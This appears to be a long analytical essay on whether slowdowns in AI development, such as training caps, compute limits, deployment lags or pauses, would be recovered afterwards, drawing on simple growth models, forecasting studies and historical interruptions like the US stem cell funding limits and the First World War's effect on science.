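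If that is right, independent researchers should rarely make the same discovery in machine learning. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) looked for such cases among 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Huang started with 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year that had no author in common and had influenced later work in similar ways. After he removed papers with few citations or no clear topic, 162 pairs remained, and in only four of them were both papers on the same topic. He concluded that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), which introduced the method, 34 of the 80 papers checked were independent simultaneous discoveries.

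This is some support for Conjecture, but it is weak evidence about delays. AI researchers post their results online within weeks, so a team that comes second often cites the first instead of publishing the same idea. Huang himself suggests this explanation. His method also counts only papers from the same year, so it misses an idea that a second team would have found 18 months later, even though that idea is still replaceable when estimating a delay.

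Other evidence favours Christiano. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found that scientific breakthroughs usually have more than one discoverer, although it left out conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work. *More of the same?* (2026) compared papers in eight fields, including machine learning, and found 139 pairs from 2025 that expressed the same idea, against about 26 a year between 2015 and 2020. Some of that rise may come from authors using the same AI tools, but the rise suggests that someone else would now find a missed idea sooner.

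None of these studies measures how long the field would have gone without a particular idea. Conjecture's argument is most convincing for the transformer and the decision to build very large language models. It is much weaker for RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, because the researchers who needed them had already chosen language models.

Conjecture argued that closing an overhang is hard to distinguish from creating a new capability, and gave chain-of-thought prompting as an example. A small circle around the text game AI Dungeon had known about the technique for a few years before it spread. Companies then began training models to reason this way, so Conjecture thought the delay had slowed AI down. Christiano replied that the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that AI companies had often discussed it on their own. If so, the idea was rediscovered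 independently, and the delay barely slowed AI progress. The two sides never settled who had the idea first.

A commenter in the same discussion argued that closing an overhang early would do no harm, provided that someone else was almost certain to close it anyway and that closing it early didn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries. As an extreme case, the commenter imagined a button that instantly completes half of all the remaining research, after which research stops for as long as that half would have taken. Powerful AI would then arrive on the same date as it would have without the button. ChatGPT doesn't meet the second condition, since even Christiano accepted that it had attracted billions of dollars.

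The last objection was that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses them in this way. Another comment in the discussion estimates the total, assuming that safety researchers make up 1–10% of all AI researchers and that their work advances capabilities a tenth as much as it would if that were their aim. Together they would speed up AI by 0.1–1%, or 0.4 to 4 days a year. The commenter thought that many people in the field would put that fraction closer to one than to a tenth, which gives 4 to 37 days a year. A headcount may also understate the influence of a few people. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critique from September 2025, counts Christiano and Amodei among a small group whose work allowed OpenAI to release ChatGPT.

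Adding up individual effects can also understate what a group could achieve together. Suppose two laboratories would each find an idea within a month of the other, and a third would need another year. If only one of the first two holds back, the field gets the idea at most a month late, but if both do, it waits about a year. The fact that others would find the idea anyway is therefore a good reason to expect little from one researcher's silence, but a much weaker reason to expect little from an agreement or law that binds everyone likely to find it.

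## How the recovery depends on what is slowed

How much of a delay developers recover depends on which research inputs keep growing during the slowdown. The simple model of catching up has only one input, which either keeps growing or doesn't, but actual measures restrict some inputs and leave others alone. A rule against very large training runs lets chip factories keep running, and a limit on chip production lets researchers keep working with the chips they have.

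| What the measure slows | What keeps growing | What happens once it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | chips, money, staff, most algorithms | fast and nearly full recovery |
| All AI research | chips and money, if customers and investors keep paying | large recovery for distant milestones, little for near ones |
| Compute for research | total chips, revenue, some algorithms | much the same, from a smaller initial delay |
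| Chip production | algorithms, skills | little recovery, and the delay may go on growing |
| Use of new models for research | chips, staff, the models themselves | normal speed returns at once, and growth in chips makes up some lost time |
| Public release | nearly everything | little to recover, since capabilities were hardly delayed |

### Caps on the largest training runs

Warnings about overhang usually concern a cap on training runs, which restricts only a small part of what developers do. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, final training runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development compute. Chips and algorithms keep improving under a cap. When the cap ends, the same money buys a larger run, better algorithms get more out of each chip, and investors expect higher returns, so they pay for an even larger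 run. The essay predicts that capabilities will "snap back" towards their old curve, though not all the way.

By a rough calculation, freezing the size of training runs for a year would initially set AI developers back 6.4 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) rises about 14-fold in a normal year. During the freeze it would rise only 3.5-fold, which is 5.6 months' worth of normal progress. At the end of the year, developers would have the algorithms, and probably the chips, to make up nearly all of the delay in one large run.

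This assumes that algorithms improve at their usual speed without larger runs. AI Impacts doubts that they would improve faster than usual. That would happen only if staff or money could move from scaling up training to inventing algorithms, or if companies are making less algorithmic progress today than they easily could. AI Impacts thinks staff might be able to switch but finds the other two possibilities implausible. It adds that some improvements appear or pay off only at larger scales, which fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

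The opposing argument is that a cap on compute would change what researchers look for. A developer who expects several times the compute next year wants methods that can use it, and has little reason to try riskier ideas for doing far more with a fixed amount. Supporters cite RWKV, an alternative to the transformer that needs less compute and that large companies had mostly ignored, and the slow move towards less precise numbers in training. But a method found this way speeds up progress after the cap ends only if it also works at large scale, and companies already have a strong incentive to look for methods that do.

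A training cap would free little compute for algorithm research. If developers moved all the compute from their final training runs to experiments, experiments would have one-ninth more compute. Research would then speed up by about 4%, based on the estimate, explained below, that ten times the compute makes research 2.5 times as fast. A larger gain would have to come from researchers choosing better directions, an effect nobody has measured. So most of the recovery after a training cap would come from work that people were going to do anyway.

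### Inputs that depend on AI progress

A stop to all AI research would also weaken the feedbacks through which better models speed up further progress, some much more than others. AI research tools would stop improving, and some researchers would leave. Investors might cut their spending as soon as they expected a long stop, because they pay partly for the promise of better models. Revenue and data from users would be less affected, because companies could keep selling the models they have. AI Impacts also mentions a feedback in the opposite direction, in which frightening new abilities provoke resistance and regulation. A stop would postpone that too, but AI Impacts expects the other feedbacks to outweigh it.

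Any input growth lost during a stop delays progress permanently, so the design of the stop matters. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a government could enforce a pause by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Companies would then have more to sell and could spend the revenue on chips that speed up research later. The group also warns that companies might stockpile training data before the pause, and that engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. It estimates that if only the United States stopped, China would catch up in about a year, after which extending the stop would do little more to delay the world's most capable AI.

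Estimates differ on how much of the recent growth depends on AI itself. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) put AI's share below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers. Chips could keep accumulating during a stop while AI's contribution stayed frozen, so Tadepalli's figure implies a larger recovery. But Tadepalli expected the extra compute because AI had made the researchers more productive, and more productive researchers can use more chips. If AI stopped improving, companies might also expand their research compute more slowly.

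### A tenfold cut in research compute

A government could also let research continue with far fewer chips. In 2026, forecasters used the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development, to estimate the effect of cutting a leading company's research compute to a tenth. The cut applied equally to experiments, running AI researchers and training. In the median case, progress was about 6 times slower than if compute had stopped growing at the same moment, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

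Progress is 10 times slower at first, however. The analysis treats training as one continuous run that keeps adding to capability:

dE/dt = T × S

E is the capability of the best model, expressed as effective compute. T is the amount of computing that goes into training each year, and S is software efficiency, or how much each unit of computing achieves with current algorithms. The relative rate of progress is then

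G = (T × S) ÷ E

On the day of the cut, T falls tenfold while S and E stay the same, so G falls tenfold. The company still has its best model and keeps finding better algorithms, though more slowly. As S rises, each remaining chip contributes more, and the additions to E grow relative to E itself. With T constant, the rate changes as follows:

dG/dt = G × (growth rate of S − G)

G rises while software improves faster than capability, and the rebound ends when the two grow at the same rate. Suppose software efficiency was growing tenfold a year before the cut, with illustrative values of a = 0.4 and b = 1 (both defined below). Compared with an uncut company at the same level of capability, progress is then 10 times slower on the first day, about 6 times slower after 21 months and eventually 5 times slower.

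To find where the slowdown settles, one needs a rule for software progress. Let X be the compute for research. The growth rate of S is proportional to

X^a × S^(−b)

The exponent a measures how strongly research responds to compute, and b measures how strongly returns diminish. They play the same roles as λ and β in the economists' equation. In interviews and surveys of AI researchers, the forecasters found that ten times the experiment compute would yield about 2.5 times the research effort, so a is about 0.4.

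Now compare the two companies at the same capability E, after the rebound. The company with fewer chips must have better software to have got that far, so let its software be m times as efficient. If N is the factor by which it is slower, the equation for G gives N = 10 ÷ m, because it has a tenth of the training compute but uses it m times as well. The rule for software gives N = 10^a × m^b, because it has less compute for experiments and its next improvements are harder to find. Replacing m with 10 ÷ N in the second expression gives

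N^(1+b) = 10^(a+b), and so N = 10^((a+b)/(1+b))

| Strength of diminishing returns | Slowdown if a = 0.4 | Slowdown if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 2.5 times | 5.0 times |
| b = 0.5 | 4.0 times | 6.3 times |
| b = 1 | 5.0 times | 7.1 times |
| b = 2 | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |

Better software makes up for much of the missing hardware if research has no diminishing returns, but the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten if returns diminish very strongly. How quickly research gets harder therefore affects the slowdown from a lasting cut, although it doesn't affect the net delay after a pause. During a lasting cut, developers have to reach each level of capability with fewer chips and better algorithms, which takes harder research than they would otherwise have needed at that level.

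That extra software becomes an advantage if the cut ends. With N equal to 6, the company's software is about 1.7 times (10 ÷ 6) as efficient as it would normally be at that level, so when the company gets its chips back, it at first progresses 1.7 times as fast as usual for its level. The advantage fades because better software is harder to improve. Growth in total compute during the cut would add to the recovery. In the simple model with research input doubling yearly, a company that works at a sixth of its normal pace for a year ends that year 9.3 months behind, but reaches a milestone due in month 36 only 1.7 months late.

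The estimate of 6 may be too low, because real companies sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. The estimate also depends on when the cut happens, and the median is closer to 5 for a cut two years before AI can fully automate coding. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the same kind of relation in reverse. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to agree to pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that could follow once AI does the research. Chips would keep accumulating during the pause, and the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030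 would take two weeks, assuming every tenfold increase in compute makes it about 5 times faster. But developers can't recover more time than they had left when the pause began. After a three-year pause, they would finish 36.5 months after it began instead of 12, about two years late.

### Limits on chip production

A limit on chip production does little at first, because developers keep the chips they already have. Its effect grows as the missing chips become a larger share of what they would otherwise have owned. The table compares three measures that each last a year, using the simple model and assuming that research input normally doubles every year. All figures are in months.

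| Measure | Behind when it ends | Net delay, due month 24 | Net delay, due month 36 | Net delay, due month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research, input keeps growing | 12.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Research at a sixth of normal pace, input keeps growing | 9.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Research continues, input stops growing | 2.9 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 11.6 |

After a year without growth in input, developers are less than three months behind, but their resources are a full year behind schedule and stay there. The recovered share is negative for every later milestone in the table. This is why AI Impacts' concern about overhang does not cover measures that make compute more expensive. Developers would recover only if chip makers later expanded faster than they had planned.

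The same pattern appears in the AI Futures Model. With one set of assumptions, AI fully automates coding in 2030. If compute stops growing for good at the start of 2027, that date moves to 2039, so progress that would have taken three years takes twelve. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, because the chips already installed by then are enough for most of the remaining work.

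Whitfill and colleagues studied a gentler case, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% success. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, so in the long run both grow in proportion to compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

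Part of the model was checked on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same and only the amount of compute varies. A single slope on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. This supports the assumed link between compute and task length, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, which matters more for a slowdown.

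OpenAI's spending projections show its compute growth slowing from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues put these projections into the model and found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period. This kind of slowdown therefore produces a growing delay and no recovery.

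Evidence from 2026 suggests that the model overestimates these delays. It leaves out research labour, including that of AI systems, and METR and Tadepalli agree that AI now accounts for a good part of the acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress depends on labour with an exponent of 0.55 and on compute with an exponent of 0.45. If algorithms and training compute had been contributing equally to growth in the time horizon, halving compute growth while labour keeps growing at the old rate would reduce that growth to 64% of its former rate, instead of 50%. Labour might also grow more slowly, though, because AI systems that do research run on chips too.

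The model would not hold at all in a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI that has automated research could keep improving its own algorithms, faster and faster, without new hardware. The article presents a compute bottleneck as the best objection to this idea. If such an explosion is possible and close, a limit on new chips would come too late to delay it much, because the existing chips would be enough.

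Compute growth may slow down even without a policy to slow it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years. A new chip factory takes four to five years, and Epoch AI thinks developers would need one at around $300 billion of investment. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

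More recent assessments also predict that compute growth will slow. In the AI Futures Model, experiment compute grows about threefold a year now and about twofold a year by 2030, unless AI as capable as people arrives first. The 2026 essay *homeostatic ai progress* argues that chip supply will lag behind demand because the people who decide on new chip factories and power supply still underestimate how much AI companies will want.

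Long lead times could help recovery at first but hinder it later. A data centre that is half built when a pause begins will probably open on schedule, so a one-year pause would barely reduce the chips available at its end. But investors commit money in stages, after seeing what earlier stages earn, so they may put off the next stage during a pause. The resulting shortage of chips would appear a few years later, when developers were trying to catch up. A lasting slowdown in compute would also weaken the recovery from any other measure, since developers would have less new compute to use in catching up.

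### Capping the share of compute for research

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies limit capability research to 15% of their compute and let auditors check. They define capability research as any work that makes AI more capable, including data generation, internal use of AI for research, and safety work that also advances capabilities. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

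In the example of an uncapped company, 66% of compute goes towards capabilities, including the customer use that feeds back into training. Capping that share at 15% would cut it by a factor of 4.4. If the AI Futures estimate for a tenfold cut carries over to smaller cuts, progress would be about 3.2 times slower. Progress that would have taken 5.5 months would then take 17.5 months, a delay of one year. A year's delay is therefore plausible if the intelligence explosion would otherwise begin around the middle of 2027, but the cap would have less time to work if the explosion began sooner.

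The cap limits research's share of compute, but total compute keeps growing. If total compute triples every year, 15% of it will equal today's 66% after about 16 months. Research compute then runs about 16 months behind its old schedule, and in the simple model the delay can't grow beyond that, even if the cap is permanent. Lifting the cap would return the missing compute all at once, and developers would begin to catch up. They might have more chips by then, because they would have served more customers in the meantime.

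A rule that only raises spending on safety might cause no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking the extra compute for safety from capability research delays subsequent capabilities, but taking it from customers delays none. The delay in Larsen and Dean's proposal comes from the limit on capability research, whatever companies do with the compute it frees.

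### Making new models wait before they do research

Developers could also delay using each new model to help build the next one. Under a deployment lag, they can do research only with models that are at least a certain number of months old. A freeze bars them from using any model above a fixed level of capability for research. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post from 2 December, that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei proposes a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project suggested a lag of perhaps nine months.

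The effect of using older models depends on how quickly AI is becoming more useful for research. Suppose AI assistance doubles the speed of research every six months. Using a 14-day-old model then makes research about 5% slower than using the newest one, and a 90-day lag makes it about 1.4 times slower. If the speed would otherwise double every six weeks, a 90-day lag makes research about 4 times slower at first. The gap then shrinks somewhat, because slower progress leaves the older model less far behind.

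A lag works best against a fast takeoff, because each improvement has to wait before it can help produce the next. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing human experts at nearly everything. A compute cap slows research from the first day, but the AI Futures Project points out that most of the time gained from a constant percentage reduction comes at relatively low levels of capability. A lag allows faster progress than a cap early on and slower progress later.

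elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, but weren't confident. They thought a combination would work best, leaving politics aside, because the cap acts immediately while the lag keeps working later on. When a lag ends, developers can use their newest models for research straight away, so research returns to its normal speed for that level of AI. To make up the lost time, they still need chips and other inputs that grew during the lag.

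Better algorithms could also let developers avoid the effects of a lag while it is still in force. A California bill from December 2026 combines a lag with a cap but exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) warns that a newly trained model below that limit can probably already outperform the larger, older models that a lag of several months would allow. Companies could then do their research with small new models and lose little time. The bill's supporters therefore want to remove or revise the exemption.

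### Holding back only public release

If companies train new models but don't release them, most of the inputs to research keep growing. AI Impacts notes that laboratories could still learn from training how to build more powerful systems. The main loss is commercial, because companies earn less from their best models, get less data from users and have less to show investors. A short hold would do little commercial harm, especially if customers kept paying for older models. Over several years, the lost revenue could reduce spending on chips, although some causes of cheaper computing, such as general progress in chip making, don't depend on releasing the newest AI.

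A hold on releasing a new model could even speed up research for a while. *homeostatic ai progress* argues that when chips are scarce, serving users and developing models compete for the same supply. If the new model would have been popular, a company that keeps it private can give its researchers the chips that users would have taken up. Whether the hold delays capabilities at all then depends on how long the company can pay for its chips without revenue from the new model.

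## What past interruptions in science and technology show

In the simple model of catching up, developers recover lost time because their inputs keep growing while they wait. A few past interruptions can be used to test this. The table shows which inputs kept growing in each case, whether the field regained its old level or only its old rate of progress, and how long that took.

| Interruption | What kept growing | What recovered | Time taken |
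|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records, from 1939 | jet engines for aircraft | nearly all of the level, briefly | about 26 years |
| US warships under the naval treaties, to 1936 | aircraft design | the carrier fleet, through wartime spending | by 1945 |
| US stem cell research, from 2001 | private, state and foreign research money | the yearly rate, without making up the missed papers | about 6 years |
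| Scientists cut off by the First World War | research in enemy countries | contact, in part, but not the scientists' relative output | no recovery in output by 1930 |

### A search through other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases of overhang, in which a war or regulation had stopped progress on a technology while an important input, such as engines or steel, kept improving. He went through 135 entries in a database of technologies' costs and production, and 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden progress. He searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the field had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the growth. He also considered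 technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The land speed record came closest to making up lost progress after an interruption. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little from then until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but these were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record for the first time in 1963, and within two years the record was almost as high as the 1920 to 1940 trend would have predicted. Then progress stopped again. Even the most expensive of these cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and Heninger thinks somebody might have used a jet engine sooner in a more important field.

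The graph for optical cables looked most like overhang, but the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a large jump. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved on to another. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology that could otherwise have advanced.

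Heninger also looked at Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years, and foreign producers kept working, so American producers should have been able to restart with better methods. He found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden drop in price.

Heninger concluded that catching up after a pause is "at least uncommon", and that AI would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. He suggested several reasons. Investors and students may leave a field that a government has stopped, and students take longer to come back. Demand for the input may fall. Governments also often extend temporary bans or replace them with lasting rules. In 1974, for example, biologists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference lifted the ban a year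 later but set strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than they were before the ban. He also cited a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that US states had narrowly adopted by referendum, about 40% of which were still in force a century later. But most of the others had ended within a few decades, so even policies with no end date often don't last.

### Objections to the choice of cases

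Readers of the AI Impacts survey asked why its summary was a flat "No" when land speed records seemed to be a counterexample. One reader suggested that AI might differ from most of the technologies surveyed because its bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In many other fields, the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. Land speed records support this point, since the engine was the bottleneck and the one partial recovery came when a better engine became available.

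Another commenter pointed to deep learning, where new hardware has often let researchers beat the best previous results by trying algorithms that older machines couldn't run. This is good evidence that better hardware speeds up progress, but weaker evidence about pauses, because the researchers had been working all along and knew what they wanted to try.

A third suggestion was the Washington Naval Treaty, which largely stopped the construction of battleships until it ended in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime, which made aircraft carriers far more useful. Heninger looked up the total tonnage of the great powers' navies and saw something like overhang in the US figures, perhaps also in the Italian ones, but not in the others. He then consulted a naval history blogger, who convinced him that the data were unreliable because they mixed warships with support vessels and seemed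 to be wrong by a factor of ten in places.

The commenter who had argued for the naval case replied that carriers mattered most. If a small escort carrier counts as 0.3 of a full-sized one, the US fleet grew from 7.3 carriers at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945, more than eightfold. But the United States built most of these because it was at war with Japan. The blogger doubted that it would have had more than 30 full-sized carriers in 1945 without the treaties or the war. The case shows how fast a country can expand production when it spends enough, and that better aircraft made the spending worthwhile, but it can't show how much of the expansion made up for ships that the treaty had prevented.

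The same commenter noted that history contains very few pauses of any kind. That weakens the survey's conclusion, because hundreds of graphs without overhang are evidence against overhang only if they include externally imposed pauses during which an input kept improving. Heninger doesn't say how many do. Land speed records and Prohibition are the clearest candidates he describes, and Prohibition has no cost data. The survey is a good reason not to assume that every pause leads to a rapid advance, but it has too few relevant cases to show how often that happens.

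### Do large advances slow down later progress?

If progress depends on a limited stock of easy ideas, an unusually large advance should use up some of them and slow later progress. Unpublished AI Impacts work, which a commenter described to Christiano in 2023, found no sign of this. Taken at face value, the result means that a technology that gets ahead of its trend stays ahead. By the same reasoning, a technology that falls a year behind should not catch up.

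The dataset was small and the analysis lacked rigorous statistics. The commenter also warned that most of the trends were close to exponential, so technologies nearing their limits might behave differently. The group chose the two models it compared partly because they were easy to check.

Even a real effect would be hard to see in such a small, scattered record of advances. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the chip industry show progress of 35% a year, while research becomes 6.8% less productive each year. Suppose a lucky discovery brought a whole year's progress at once. Research would then be about 6.8% less productive than expected, so growth would fall by only about two percentage points, from 35% to about 33% a year, and the effect would take ten years to fade by half.

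Large advances can also make new, easy improvements possible. When engineers moved to a new generation of optical cable, they used up one idea but gained a design they could keep refining. The result is therefore some evidence against a large, rapid exhaustion of ideas, but it is compatible with the slow exhaustion Bloom and colleagues measured. It also doesn't test whether growing inputs help a field catch up.

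### US stem cell research after 2001

Economists have better data on what happens when a government restricts research. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. They could still study new lines with private or state money, but had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded research.

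*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting how many papers by American and foreign scientists each year cited 16 important stem cell papers from before the limits. The comparison group was 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields had taken off in 1998, but the limits applied only to stem cells. If American research fell further behind foreign research in stem cells than in RNA interference, the limits were the likely cause.

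| Years | US output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

Output was lowest in 2003, at 40% of the expected level. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from that level. The fall in 2001 began too early for the August announcement to explain all of it, since papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute part of it to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election.

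US stem cell scientists caught up while the limits were still in force by finding other resources. Output at the top 25 US universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State governments also promised money, but the first grants came only in December 2005, after the recovery had started.

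American scientists' yearly output had recovered by 2007, but they had not begun to make up the work they missed. If each year counts equally, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to nearly three years of expected output. To make that up, the scientists would have had to publish more than expected for several years. The loss to the science itself was smaller, because foreign groups kept publishing and Americans could build on their results.

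A second study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found less damage. It counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. The study found that, after a short lag, the limits had no significant effect on total US output. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no decline in the American share, although it said the limits might have caused a short delay after 2001.

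The two main studies disagree less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after 1998, so even a severe shortfall in 2001–2003 barely changes the total through 2010. Furman and colleagues detect the shortfall because they examine those early years separately. The longer record supports their finding that the yearly publication rate recovered, but shows no sign of an unusually productive period afterwards.

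Research that the limits targeted directly did worse. Vakili and colleagues cite Moon and Cho, who found that the United States fell about 6% behind in creating new cell lines, compared with its performance in the field as a whole. That work made up less than a tenth of the papers. American scientists often did it with partners in countries with fewer restrictions, which probably kept the loss small.

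### Scientists cut off by the First World War

World War I left most scientists able to work but cut them off from much of the research they relied on. It split the leading scientific countries between the Allies and the German-led Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists kept the Central Powers' scientists out of most international meetings, a boycott that officially lasted until 1926.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used library stamps to measure how long foreign journals took to reach Harvard. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s. By 1927 deliveries were almost back to normal. In scientific papers, the share of citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations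 to older enemy research didn't fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it.

Iaria and colleagues tracked the output of 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the best research from the enemy side with fields that had relied on the best from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German work, while American biologists had mostly used American and British work. After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists.

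Citations between the former enemy sides began to rise again after 1919 but were still below their pre-war level in 1930. By then, the relative output of scientists who had relied on enemy research still showed no recovery. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side had a smaller, temporary decline that wasn't statistically significant.

During the war and the boycott, scientists on each side produced results that the other side hadn't read. When the journals arrived, these results became a stock of known but unused ideas, which is one kind of overhang. The scientists who had lost the most access didn't publish more than usual in the late 1920s, which suggests that such a stock isn't enough for rapid catching up. This fits the simple model, in which unused ideas make up for lost time only when research input also grows.

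However, this evidence is about individual careers, and a whole field might have done better. The study followed scientists who already had university posts in 1914, so it leaves out younger scientists who could start from the newest research when they entered later. Physics went through the quantum revolution in the same years, with large contributions from Germans and Austrians, so a field can advance quickly even while many of its older members remain behind.

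### How closely these cases resemble AI

AI differs from the past cases mainly in how fast its inputs grow. Heninger's survey begins with the example of a five-year ban. If the research input for an ordinary technology grows by 5% a year and progress is proportional to it, developers would return from the ban with 28% more input and at first advance 28% faster than before. On a graph with a few scattered data points, that would look much like a return to the old rate.

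AI developers might return from a ban able to put far more effort into research than before. In the AI Futures Model, compute for experiments grows about threefold a year, and its forecasters estimate that research effort rises with compute to the power of 0.4. If both figures held through a five-year ban, research effort would be 3^(0.4 × 5), or nine, times as high at the end as at the start. The resulting speedup would be easy to see on a graph of AI progress, even if long training runs kept developers from using all of the added effort at first. The lack of visible catching up in fields that grow more slowly is therefore weak evidence that AI wouldn't catch up.

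The stem cell limits restricted one source of money in one country, and scientists found other sources. Companies could respond similarly to a narrow AI rule by moving work abroad or to methods the rule didn't cover, and so make up part of the slowdown before it ended. But even the richest universities took about three years to find money and build separate laboratories, and a company that needs tens of thousands of chips can't replace them with a donor's grant. A compute limit in all the leading countries would leave developers fewer alternatives than the stem cell scientists had.

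In one respect, catching up would also be harder in AI than it was for land speed records. Makers of jet engines lost nothing when people stopped building very fast cars, because the cars were a negligible part of their market. AI companies buy a large share of the world's most advanced chips, and some types of chip have no other use. If a pause reduced orders, chip makers would expand more slowly, and AI developers would have fewer chips to help them catch up afterwards.

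Nuclear power is close to the opposite extreme. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules made them much more expensive. Heninger notes that supporters of nuclear power hope costs will fall tenfold if governments relax the rules, which would only bring back the prices of the 1960s. If the early trend had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper than they are. Nobody expects that, partly because the cost of materials rules it out, so the comparison is a poor test of overhang. One commenter gave a more useful reason to expect a slow recovery, which is that the industry would first have to rebuild its workforce and suppliers, because both had depended on new reactors.

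A short pause in AI would probably be more like that of jet engines, since chip factories and data centres already under construction would mostly open on time. During a ten-year pause, the suppliers would have to find other customers or shrink, and AI would become more like nuclear power.

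## What a year is worth early and late

Christiano's second question in 2023 was how valuable time is now compared with later. A slowdown gives people extra months with AI at about today's level, but when developers catch up afterwards, people have fewer months with the stronger AI that arrives a few years later.

### The break-even rule

Take a slowdown that leaves AI a full year behind. It adds one year now, and faster progress later removes r years, where r is the recovered share (not the economists' ratio with the same letter). Count a present year as worth 1 for making AI safe, and a later year as worth w. In present years, the result is

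gain = 1 − r × w

The slowdown breaks even when w = 1 ÷ r.

| Recovered share (r) | Worth of a later year (w) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |

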